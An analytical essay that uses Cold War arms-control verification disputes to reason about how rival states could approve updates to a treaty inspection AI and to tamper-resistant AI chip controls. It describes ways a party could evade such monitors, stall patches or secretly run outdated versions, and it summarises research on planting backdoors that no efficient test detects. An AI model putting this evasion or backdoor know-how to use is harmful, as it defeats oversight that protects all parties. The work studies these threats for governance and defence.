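Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and it came into force ten years later. It lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), a state must give at least 72 hours' notice and finish its mission within 96 hours of arriving. The host may propose a different route for safety reasons but may not close off territory for any other reason. The treaty's annexes, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists, set a quota of flights for each country, such as 12 for Turkey and 2 for Portugal.

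Because the host cannot choose the route, it depends on limits on the cameras. The treaty permits only certain kinds of sensor, and every member must be able to buy each device. Cameras may have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres. The treaty text published by the OSCE, the European security organisation, defines ground resolution as the smallest distance on the ground at which two objects still appear separate. Resolution becomes finer as the aircraft flies lower, so each camera also needs a minimum flying height. A camera that can separate objects 30 centimetres apart from 3,000 metres could separate objects 15 centimetres apart from 1,500 metres.

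An aircraft and its sensors had to pass certification before flying a mission, and every member could send experts to take part. The experts examined the aircraft on the ground, watched it photograph calibration targets from the air, and studied the results with the owner. According to Law Insider's *Common use of Certification Report Clause in Contracts*, a page in a database of legal clauses, their joint report had to establish that the aircraft was of a declared type, that its sensors belonged to a permitted category and kept within the limits, and that the owner had supplied the technical information on them. The report also set the minimum height for any sensor whose resolution changed with height.

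The host could inspect the aircraft again when it arrived, and its officials flew with the crew. The sensors had covers that the crew could remove only from outside the aircraft, which prevented filming on the way to and from the mission. The host could also refuse the visitors' aircraft and supply its own, which the encyclopaedia entry *Treaty on Open Skies* calls the "taxi option". This option removed the danger of a hidden camera, but the visitors then had to authenticate an aircraft that the host had prepared.

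Both the observing state and the host received the images from an Open Skies flight, and any other member could buy a copy. This made it hard for the observing state to doctor an image, because the host could produce its own copy.

Certification checked a particular aircraft against the existing rules. Changes to the rules, such as a new category of sensor or an improvement to an existing one, went to the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna. The commission could decide only if none of its 34 members objected, which amounted to a 34-of-34 quorum.

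### From film to digital sensors

Film was becoming expensive and hard to obtain, and the members had long expected to move to digital cameras. In February 2016 Russia asked to fly a digital camera over the United States, which met strong opposition in Washington. The heads of US Strategic Command and the Defense Intelligence Agency warned Congress that the flights were helping Russia gather intelligence on American bases and infrastructure. They worried about how much data a digital camera could collect and what Russia could extract from it by computer. Defenders of the treaty answered that a digital camera had to meet the same 30-centimetre limit as a film camera. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that this is less detailed than commercially available imagery.

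The defenders were right about the limit, but it applied to a single picture as the camera took it, not to what a computer could find by sharpening the pictures or comparing thousands of them. Russia could already scan its film and process the scans, so the digital camera only made this analysis easier. The same difficulty would arise with an inspection AI. A host might agree to let a modest model read its logs, then find years later that a better model can extract far more from them.

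In September 2018, Russia presented the Tu-214ON, a newer aircraft with digital sensors, for certification. The other delegations signed, but the American delegation declined, and Russian officials complained that it had given no technical reason. The United States signed later that month, and the aircraft flew over American territory the following April. The delay did little harm to the treaty's work because Russia still had older certified aircraft.

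The treaty's larger problems were mainly disputes over flight restrictions and image sharing, not cameras. Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and the United States cited this among other alleged violations. President Trump announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise in writing that they would not pass images of Russia to the Americans. Dissatisfied with their replies, it left in December 2021.

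The remaining 32 members can still fly over one another, but they have lost access to the two countries with by far the largest nuclear arsenals. Governments kept the images they already held. The treaty restricts how members may use images, but it gave nobody a practical way to take back a departing member's copies. A state that left an agreement on an inspection AI could likewise keep any reports and logs it had received, and the weights too if it had ever held a usable copy.

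### An X-ray machine for Votkinsk

The dispute at Votkinsk was much earlier and more tense. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in the Ural Mountains, had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the similar-looking SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The neutron test that inspectors used elsewhere did not work at the factory gate, because the missiles did not yet have warheads to give off neutrons.

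The treaty's inspection protocol, also on the Federation of American Scientists website, allowed the United States to keep up to 30 inspectors at the factory gate. They could measure departing railcars and image the contents of any canister that the Soviet side declared to hold a missile of that size. They could also have canisters opened to look at the missiles inside, but only eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had a similar post outside a former missile plant at Magna, Utah.

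American inspectors began work at Votkinsk in July 1988, before the X-ray machine, CargoScan, was ready, so they had to rely on hand measurements and the eight openings. Suppose the factory shipped 80 missiles a year and the inspectors opened eight at random. They would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a single SS-20 among the 80, and about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one of five. A working scanner could check all 80. The US government said it would not regard its monitoring as fully operational until the scanner was in use, according to an official history by the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that ran the inspections, republished in 2019.

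Soviet officials had to approve the machine twice, first by accepting the technical documents and later by accepting the installed equipment and its operating procedures. In between, Soviet engineers had to finish the building, and the Americans had to ship and test the equipment. The modules were in place by mid-November 1989. On 21 December the two governments signed a memorandum setting out the rules for using the machine, and the X-ray source followed in January 1990. American experts tested the system and declared it ready.

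### What the machine could show

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online, allowed inspectors to identify a missile while limiting what they could see of its design. They needed only the length and diameter of the second stage to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20, so their scans were limited to a section 339 centimetres long, which covered the 307-centimetre straight part of the stage and a margin at each end. Within that section, they could image only the top and bottom edges. A central band 139 centimetres high was off limits, which hid most of the inside of the stage.

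At the slower of the two permitted speeds, 15 centimetres a second, the scan would take about 23 seconds. The Soviet side marked on the railcar where the beam should start and stop. It could shield the forbidden areas, and it attached radiation detectors to the car so that both sides could see afterwards where the X-rays had gone. Before each scan, the two sides picked two detectors at random and tested them with a known dose. If a scan went beyond the agreed area, the inspectors had to erase the image in front of Soviet officials and start again.

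The inspectors could not switch the machine on, even for a test, without telling the Soviet side first. Soviet officials could measure the strength of the beam with their own equipment, so they had evidence of how the machine behaved each time it was used and did not have to trust what the Americans had said about its design.

The memorandum also let a railcar leave without a scan if the inspectors could not repair a faulty machine within four hours. But if the host had caused the fault, the railcar had to wait until the machine worked again. These terms stopped the inspectors from holding up the factory with a broken machine and gave the host no reason to break the machine. The four-hour rule didn't fit a case where the machine's owners considered it ready but the host did not.

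The two governments had also left some details for later. They had three months after installation to finish testing two types of radiation detector, and they still had to agree on how to judge whether a poor image meant a faulty machine. So when the Americans declared CargoScan ready, the Soviet side had some grounds for saying the work was unfinished.

### Nine days in March 1990

In late February Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each point by citing the treaty and the memorandum but did not persuade them. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets also worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel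 and what design details they might reveal. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that, in the Soviet view, some technical features of the machine did not exactly match the memorandum.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. The inspectors measured it and asked to scan it. The procedure relied on the host to move the railcar to the scanner, so the inspectors could not proceed when Soviet officials refused. The two sides agreed to put the railcar in a nearby inspection building while their governments talked. American inspectors and Soviet guards watched it together for more than a week.

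Waiting cost the factory money because its customer, the Soviet defence ministry, fined it for late deliveries. Soviet officials told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help pay.

On 9 March the Soviet side announced that the railcar was leaving and that others would follow without a scan. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He had photographs taken and asked for the canister to be opened. The inspectors shone torches inside and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25, since the SS-20 had two. Later that day two more missiles left after being inspected manually but not scanned.

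Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. American officials were worried for political as well as technical reasons, because a new treaty on long-range missiles was under negotiation and conservative senators were already using the delays to argue that nobody could verify arms control agreements with the Soviet Union.

Each government then sent a small team of experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, the teams agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine do what the memorandum required. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March. According to Lifflander, the Americans classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which probably made it easier for both governments to drop the matter.

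The inspectors had good evidence of what the first of the three unscanned missile canisters held because they had looked inside it, but the manual checks on the other two gave weaker evidence. There was no sign that the Soviet Union was hiding an SS-20. Its concerns about design secrets were plausible and matched the limits that the memorandum had already placed on the machine. But a government trying to move a few banned missiles could have raised the same concerns, and the inspectors would have seen much the same thing during those few days.

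### Who had to consent, and what happened meanwhile

| | Open Skies digital cameras | CargoScan at Votkinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to consent | All members for a change to the rules, and the states taking part in each certification | The Soviet Union, first to the documents and then to the installed machine |
| What happened while consent was missing | Russia could use its older, certified aircraft | Manual inspection, then a nine-day hold on one missile, then three departures without a scan |
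| What evidence the objector could demand | Technical data, an inspection of the aircraft and test images | Technical documents, radiation readings from each scan and its own measurements of the beam |
| How long it took | Days or weeks for the 2018 signature, but years for the change as a whole | About five weeks for the dispute, and 22 months from the treaty's entry into force to regular scanning |

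In both cases the objecting party had a veto in practice, though for different reasons. The Open Skies members had written one into their procedures. At Votkinsk the Americans had a legal right to scan the missiles, but the Soviet side controlled the railway. An inspecting state with a legal right to update its AI would be in the same position as the Americans at Votkinsk if the host's engineers had to install the update.

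The Open Skies dispute was much less urgent than the one at Votkinsk because the old cameras could do the same job as the new ones. At Votkinsk, inspectors using the old method could open only eight missiles a year, so each week without the scanner left a gap in the inspections. A state proposing a repair to an inspection AI would often be in a position closer to Votkinsk. The old version would still run, but the state would know that the old version missed something.

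### What should apply while an update is in dispute

The parties to an inspection AI can choose one of the three conditions seen at Votkinsk as the rule during a dispute: the old version stays in use, the inspected activity proceeds without AI inspection, or the activity stops until the parties agree. The second is the worst, because a party with something to hide gains by objecting.

Stopping the inspected activity during a dispute gives the host a strong reason to settle, as the factory's fines did, but it also lets the inspecting party harass the host. Suppose the AI inspects a data centre, and the host may not start new training runs while an update is in dispute. If this idles 10,000 processors that could each earn $2 an hour, the host loses $480,000 a day. The inspecting party could propose a doubtful update just to cause that loss.

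It is better to start by keeping the old version in service until the new one is ready. The 1989 memorandum's rules for the Soviet post at Magna are a useful model. The inspectors there had no X-ray machine, so they had the right to look at the missile stages directly. Either side could end that arrangement and have the Soviet inspectors install a scanner instead. The inspectors would then keep the right to look directly for at least nine months, and longer if the scanner was still not working.

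Keeping the old AI would leave its existing faults in place, so the parties would also need a substitute check. Human inspectors could provide this check, as they would after one party stopped the AI. The state that proposed the repair could send them to examine a limited number of sites or files of the kind the AI was misjudging. Without a limit, a state could invent faults to get more visits. If the limit is too low, the host can wait until the visits run out. The eight openings at Votkinsk would have raised that problem if the dispute had lasted for months.

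Proposing a repair to an inspection AI carries a risk that requesting CargoScan did not. Both governments already knew that a tape measure could not show what was inside a canister, so the request for a scanner revealed no new weakness. But if state A shows state B a repair to the AI, B may learn exactly which trick the current version misses. B could then object to the repair and use the trick while the argument continued. The extra visits should therefore begin on the day A discloses the fault, without waiting for B to refuse the repair.

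The parties could also exempt small changes from the full procedure. The memorandum let inspectors keep spare parts on site and replace a device with one of similar purpose and characteristics, if the other side agreed at the time. Such a replacement did not count as an amendment. The two sides could also try different procedures that achieved the same results while the treaty's commission considered them. These rules would suit a new disk or processor for an inspection AI fairly well, but they would suit a retrained model badly because the parties could not easily tell whether its characteristics were still similar.

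The rules for new portable equipment were stricter. If the host doubted that a device was suitable and the inspectors could not persuade it, the device stayed out. Both sides then wrote down their views and sent them to their governments. For an AI update, the same rule would protect the host from a rushed backdoor and at least leave a written objection that experts could examine. But it sets no deadline for a decision, so the parties would have to add one.

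Fast approval of upgrades matters more for AI than it did for missiles. An SS-25 was the same length in 1990 as in 1988, so CargoScan was still useful when it arrived late. AI developers release new leading models every few months, and at one every four months, five would appear in the 22 months it took to get CargoScan into regular use. An inspection AI that only watches video would not need an update for each release, but one that tests other models for dangerous abilities might need new tests for every generation. If approval took 22 months, it would be testing for abilities that newer models had long since surpassed.

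Most of those 22 months went on building the site and the machine and writing rules for the first time, work the parties would not have to repeat for every update. The dispute itself lasted about five weeks, and the experts settled it in only five days together. That pace might be acceptable for an inspection AI if the old version and some human checks continued in the meantime. But the experts at Votkinsk were arguing about things they could measure, such as where the X-rays went and which part of the missile appeared in the image. Experts arguing over whether a retrained model might contain a backdoor would have nothing so definite to measure, and five days would be of little use if they did not know what evidence would settle the dispute.

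## The update rules proposed for treaty-bound AI chips

Under a 2025 proposal for controlling AI chips, each version of the controlling software would expire after a few months, and the chips would stop working unless the states concerned signed a new version or extended the old one. Neither the Open Skies Treaty nor the INF Treaty set such a deadline for accepting a new instrument. The proposal covers in detail what happens when states that share a device cannot agree on how to change it, which is also the main difficulty with an inspection AI.

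### The device

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system for AI chips called a "flexHEG". Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. A small computer, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys, and designers could also make it destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

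The guarantee processor can report on the chip's work, for example by signing a statement that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computing. It can also block forbidden work, which in Scher and Thiergart's example is training spread over more than 16 processors. An inspection AI would do only the reporting.

In 2025 the device was still a design. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, wanted it ready by 2027 for the large data centres that companies were planning. They estimated that, once a manufacturer started work, chips with the processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the leading edge of AI.

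### Signatures and expiry dates

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes that a device accept an update only if every approver has signed it. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and their public keys would be installed in each device at the factory. Each update would expire after a set time, such as three months, measured by a clock in the device. If the operator had not installed a newer version by then, the device would lock down. A fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend the life of the current version.

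If there were no expiry date, an operator could ignore an update that tightened the rules. Expiry also serves as an off switch. Petrie and colleagues consider it the only reliable remote one, because a device's owner controls what reaches the device and could block a shutdown message. States could use the same method to stop a copy of an inspection AI in a building they cannot enter.

Aarne and Petrie require every approver's signature so that the others cannot target one of them with a rule, for instance by slowing down a type of chip that only one state uses. They also consider requiring only k of n votes, but a major state would probably insist on holding n − k + 1 votes, enough to veto any change.

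Requiring unanimous approval lets the approver most willing to take risks determine how strict the rules can be, and each additional approver may be even more willing to take risks. With an inspection AI, the state that wanted the weakest inspection would decide how good the AI could become.

### How an approver could abuse the rules

If nobody could extend an old version, any approver could threaten to let every device lock down unless the others made concessions. Aarne and Petrie worry most about an approver that has secretly broken the protection on its own devices. It could refuse to sign anything, and its rivals' chips would stop while its own kept running.

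Extensions remove much of that threat but allow another trick. Suppose an extension needs only one signature, and all the approvers sign a stricter version. One of them could then secretly extend the old version and keep using it in some of its data centres, where the devices cannot detect that a newer version exists.

The obvious remedy, requiring more signatures for an extension, brings back the original threat. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could refuse to sign until the third gave them something they wanted.

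Another remedy is attestation, in which each device would report which version it was running. Rollback protection would then stop the operator from returning to an older version. But a state could move some of its chips to a secret data centre and claim they had gone missing in transit. This excuse would be much less convincing for an inspection AI, which might run on two machines rather than a hundred thousand chips.

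Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's private key in its own guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or date on everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research. Petrie and Aarne explain that part of the difficulty is proving that an approver did not sign an update. Showing the signature is enough to prove that it did, but proving that it did not would probably take evidence from every device that holds the key.

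Rollback protection rewards a state for updating last. Nobody can go back after installing a stricter version, so a state that lets the others install it first is the only one that can still break the new rule until its own version expires. A shorter lifetime for each version narrows this gap but gives operators more work. Petrie and Aarne propose short-term licences that state the oldest version a device may run. A one-way data link could bring the licences into an isolated site without letting anything out. If the device measured time by counting the processor's cycles, an operator could save up permitted use by leaving the processor idle.

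A device whose software had expired could also switch to a restricted mode instead of stopping. This fallback would always allow some harmless work, such as small computations or programs that the approvers had cleared in advance, so a threat to withhold signatures would be much weaker. But if the fallback had a security flaw, nobody could make its users fix it. The designers would also find it hard to decide how much work to allow, because too much would make the rules pointless and too little would be hardly better than a lockdown.

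Under the last remedy, the approvers would begin with severe restrictions and could only loosen them over time. Operators would want to install each update because it gave them more freedom, so the updates would not need to expire and no approver could use expiry as a threat. But the approvers could not add a restriction when a new danger appeared or force anyone to install a security patch.

### A dispute over a patch

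The following invented dispute extends Aarne and Petrie's rules to an inspection AI, which they do not discuss. States A and B each host a copy of the same AI. They install the current version on day 0, and it will expire on day 90. On day 60, A reports that the AI misses a way of disguising a forbidden training run, and supplies a patch. B tests the patch for ten days, then refuses to sign it on day 70, saying that it may contain a backdoor.

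If either state can extend the old version's use without the other's consent, B can sign an extension on day 89, which keeps the AI running until day 180, and then sign another. The monitoring never stops, but the flaw remains. If B is using that flaw to disguise a training run, it can continue to do so without breaking a rule.

If an extension needs both signatures, A has to choose on day 89 between extending a version it knows is faulty and letting both copies lock down the next day. A might threaten a lockdown to make B accept the patch. This would work only if B were honest, because an honest B would not want to lose its view of A's data centres, while a cheating B would be glad to see the AI stop.

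Expiry puts pressure on the right party for AI chips, because a state loses something valuable when its chips lock down. Locking down an inspection AI instead helps a state that is cheating, because it gains time without losing anything.

As a compromise, Aarne and Petrie propose requiring every approver's signature for an update but only a majority's for an extension. With only two approvers, a majority means both, so an extension needs the same signatures as an update.

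| Approvers | Signatures for an update | Majority needed for an extension | Refusals that cause a lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A third approver, C, would make the compromise possible. On day 89, C could sign an extension with either A or B, so neither state could cause a lockdown alone. C could also sign for 14 days instead of 90, which would require B to defend its refusal again on day 104. But the patch would still need all three signatures, so C could keep the faulty version running indefinitely but could not get it repaired unless both A and B agreed.

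To overcome B's refusal, the parties would also have to let any two of the three approve an update. C might then receive the patch on day 70, test it, and sign it on day 80. B would have to run software that it had rejected, in a building full of its secrets. It would accept this only if it had great confidence in how C reached its decisions, and the proposals for AI chips offer little help with that. Aarne and Petrie specify how many approvers must sign but not how an approver should investigate a disputed update. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into its rules, the institution that settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms, but analyses only the mechanisms. Even with its own engineers and test data, C might not be able to tell whether a retrained model contained a backdoor. Researchers have tried to find out by experiment whether such backdoors can be detected.

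With a restricted fallback, the AI would stop making judgements on day 90, but the cameras and logs would keep recording under joint lock, as they could after one state stopped the AI. The device could also keep checking the hashes of the models each state had declared. Once the parties agreed on a working version of the AI, that version could examine the stored records.

Petrie and Aarne similarly suggest running improved checking software over old logs from AI chips to find breaches that earlier software missed. This would make B's refusal riskier, because B might gain several months, but the repaired AI would eventually check everything B had done in that time. The stored records would not deter a state that expected to stall indefinitely, or that planned to leave the agreement once its secret project was finished. The fallback would also have to run for years without repairs, so a simple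 recorder would be more suitable than an AI model.

Of these rules, the fallback looks the most useful for two states that cannot agree on a third state, because it allows evidence collection to continue without anyone's signature. If they can agree on a third state, it would make sense to use both that state and the fallback.

### Proving a flaw without teaching it

A has to convince B that the flaw exists before B can be expected to sign a patch. The simplest proof is a disguised training record that the AI wrongly classifies as innocent, but showing B that record also gives B an example to copy.

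A is in danger only if B is cheating, which is also when B is most likely to refuse the patch. The extra human inspections should therefore begin on the day A discloses the flaw.

Events in August 2026 suggest that A could not protect itself for long by describing the flaw only vaguely. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, was dealing with a flaw that let outsiders read files they should not have been able to reach. CIRCL (2026), a computer security centre in Luxembourg, dates the report of the flaw to 11 August, a public patch for discussion to 14 August and the finished release to 20 August. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Madhavapeddy's website began to receive probes for that kind of flaw about ten minutes after he shared the patch.

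Madhavapeddy then tried it himself. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes him saying that his AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro then wrote the exploit in under a minute.

A blind spot in an AI model is different from a coding error, and nobody has shown that a hint is enough to find one so quickly. But B could search in much the same way if it had a copy of the model or a good imitation. The patch would also help, because B could run the old and new versions on a million invented records and look at those where their answers differed. The parties could make this harder by allowing tests only at a shared site and limiting how many records each side could try.

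Keeping quiet is also risky, because B may find the flaw anyway. AI Central's *Examine Your Assumptions* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in August to find two serious flaws in PHP, the language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Wiz, another security firm, found them independently a few days later with help from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The code had been in use for more than a decade.

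An enclave could let A prove that the flaw exists without revealing what it is, much as the double-blind trials let testers keep their questions secret. A would supply secret test records, and the enclave would report only that the new version caught a violation that the old one missed. B would learn that there was a flaw, but not whether A's records were realistic or whether the patch did anything else. A third approver could examine the records and vouch for them.

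A could also write a full description of the flaw on day 60 and give B a hash of it. Once the patch was in place, A would hand over the description, and B could check it against the hash. This would expose a state that had invented a flaw to get its software into a rival's building, but only after B had let the software in.

B has one modest reason to believe A. The AI also inspects A, so if A had found a blind spot and wanted to cheat, it would have done better to say nothing.

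### A veto over retraining

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to replace a device's whole system and a smaller majority to change a setting within an agreed range. The parties to an inspection AI could similarly let either state adjust an alarm threshold between two fixed limits, but require both states' signatures for new code.

Each state would probably insist on a veto over retraining, since its experts cannot read a change to the weights as they would read new code. Without a veto, a state might have to let a model it could not examine go through its most secret records.

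Yet the veto would fall on the kind of update that an AI model most needs as the systems it inspects improve.

The parties could reduce the damage by repairing as much as possible without retraining. If A has found a way to disguise a training run, its engineers may be able to write a small, readable program that runs alongside the model and checks for that disguise. The parties could agree in advance that such a program may only add alarms and never cancel one. This would reverse Aarne and Petrie's idea of rules that can only loosen, because a looser inspection AI would miss more.

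An added program of this kind could not stop the AI from seeing violations, so a backdoor that hides them would be much less of a worry. The program could still raise false alarms or use them to leak a secret. Limiting it to a single yes or no for each batch of records would keep any leak small, and its false alarms would take up some of the host's time. Even so, B could reasonably drop its veto over such a program and keep it for changes to the weights.

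The method would work only for flaws that an engineer can describe. If the AI had become generally worse at understanding how new models were trained, no small program would fix it, and the parties would be arguing about retraining again.

### How long a version should last

Three months is a long time to leave a known flaw open. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* reports that in July 2026, a flaw in the website software WordPress was attacked 90 minutes after the patch came out. A 90-day lifetime is 1,440 times as long. The US cybersecurity agency gave federal bodies three days to deal with one of the two weaknesses involved.

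WordPress could act quickly because it didn't need anyone's consent. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress released the patches on 17 July and turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions. Two rival states would be unlikely to give any publisher that power over an inspection AI.

The PHP flaws took much longer to repair. According to the timeline reproduced in an October post by Willison (2026), Wiz reported them on 24 August, the PHP security team acknowledged the report on 21 September, and patches came out on 21 October. That took 58 days with no rival governments involved. If A's engineers needed as long to repair the flaw they reported on day 60, the patch would be ready on day 118, four weeks after the old version had expired.

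*AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, describes website operators who took their sites offline because they did not think they could patch a known flaw before hackers arrived. That was a sensible precaution for a website, but an inspection AI that went offline for the same reason would leave a gap in inspections that a cheating party could exploit.

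The same report includes evidence that the danger is smaller than it sounds. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, argued that AI tends to find exotic flaws that are hard to exploit. A day after the outages began, the security firm Hunt.io had seen many attempts on the PHP flaw but no working attack tool among the criminals it tracked. The head of Cloudflare, however, mentioned anecdotal evidence of break-ins. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a Google finding that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026. Many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

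These averages describe criminals who can choose among thousands of targets. A state trying to deceive one inspection AI would concentrate on that system, and it could afford to. AI Central reports that the start-up depthfirst spent about $1,000 on computing to find 21 previously unknown flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. An inspection AI that watched video would need software of that kind, and the host would control much of what its cameras filmed.

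Shortening the licence lifetime to a week would get approved patches installed faster but would not help get them approved. If renewals needed both signatures, each state would have 52 chances a year to cause a lockdown instead of four. The parties could avoid this by requiring both signatures for a new version but letting either state renew the licence for the version in force. Once both had signed a patch, the next licence would require it, so neither could delay installing it for long.

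If licences lasted two weeks and the parties renewed them every week, a missed renewal would leave a week to find out what had happened. Petrie and colleagues suggest a similar overlap for states that make temporary commitments about their own chips, so that a refusal to renew gives warning before the current commitment expires.

With single-signature renewals, a state could no longer stop the copy on its rival's territory by withholding its signature. This loss is limited because the copy that reads a state's secrets is in that state's own building, where the state can cut the power. A state could still secretly extend an old version, but there would be so few machines that inspectors could check each one.

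### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie also ask whether two states would keep an agreement on AI development if either could gain by breaking it first. In their model, both states comply at first, but one may start cheating in secret. Once the other detects this, it abandons the agreement too, and they race.

The model sets the value of continued cooperation at 1. U(W) is the value that a state places on winning the race, measured against that 1. P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems. P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins if it is the first to defect, meaning to break the agreement. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The agreement is stable as long as cheating is worth less than cooperating:

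U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so cheating looks worthwhile to a state only if it believes its chance of winning, P(W|D), is above 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74.

The figure for catastrophe draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Aarne and Petrie raise it because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the average future. The 1.5 is a judgement. If states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, they say, winning might be worth anything from 2 to 10. The same formula gives these limits for other values:

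| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit on P(W\|D) if P(doom) is 5% | If P(doom) is 10% | If P(doom) is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

Where the limit is below 0.5, a state benefits from cheating even if cheating gives it no head start. The reassuring result therefore depends heavily on how much the two governments want to win, which nobody can measure.

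Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications in their model. It values losing to a rival at 0, though a government would probably rather lose than see everyone destroyed. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit in their example would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. The model also treats cheating as all or nothing, while real states might refuse one inspection or run one doubtful experiment. And it implies that if the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even a state certain to win would not cheat. They call this unrealistic, because a state so far ahead could slow down and make the race safer.

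The states may also start from unequal positions. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would value the race at 1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08, and would stay out of the agreement unless the other side offered it something more.

An inspection AI affects P(W|D) because the sooner the other side detects cheating, the smaller the cheater's lead. Suppose a working AI would keep P(W|D) at 0.55. Cheating would then be worth 0.74, and the agreement would hold. If a blocked repair left the AI unable to detect one kind of training run, P(W|D) might rise to 0.85, and cheating would be worth 1.15. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate how a dispute over one patch could undo an agreement that both sides had wanted to keep.

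### Why a broken lock is worse than a broken monitor

The model also bears on whether a shared device should enforce rules or only report. If A discovers that B has fooled a monitor, A can drop its restraint the same day. If B has broken an enforcement device, A's chips still follow the rules, and A can't change them without B's signature, which B can withhold while it pulls ahead. A flaw in the device's software might also free a very large number of B's chips at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect P(W|D) to be higher under enforcement, and think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable.

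They see an argument for enforcement, because under verification alone both states keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, and a dangerous race could begin overnight if the agreement collapsed. Enforcement would also be safer if a few hours of cheating could decide the outcome, but in 2025 they did not find that scenario particularly plausible.

An inspection AI stays safer in this comparison as long as it only reports. After a dispute like the one over A's patch, the parties might be tempted to link the inspected data centres to the AI so that their chips stop whenever it does, because a cheat gains when the AI locks down. A lockdown would then harm both sides. But if B had secretly freed its own chips from the link, it could stop A's chips by blocking the AI's renewal.

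It would be safer to write the pause into the agreement as a duty and leave the chips under each state's control. A state could break that duty, but its rival would be free to restart its own data centres as soon as it found out.

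## Retraining experiments: can a hidden change in an update be found?

In the invented dispute over A's patch, B refused to sign because the patch might contain a backdoor. That veto is useful only if B's experts can tell a sound update from a rigged one. If they can't, B will block repairs that both sides need, or sign updates it should have blocked. B's experts can search the retrained model for a backdoor, or they can check how A produced the model. Research up to November 2026 gives B more reason to rely on checking the process, though that method also has a gap.

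### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain conditions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. A test is efficient, roughly, if a computer can finish it in a reasonable time even when the model is large. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few digits of any application so that the model approves the loan.

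If the bank can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor in any kind of model. Even if the bank could also query a version without the backdoor, it would have no practical way to find an application for which the two give different answers. The proof of this assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature.

A bank that can read the weights and the training data is harder to deceive. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can still deceive such a bank with two simple kinds of model, one of which is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The company trains the model with the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, which nobody knows how to solve quickly, are in fact hard.

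All these models are classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the two simple kinds are very different from a modern language model, which has many layers. The theorem therefore leaves open whether B could find a hidden change in an update by reading the weights. But it does show that B cannot rule one out just by querying the model, however many queries B makes.

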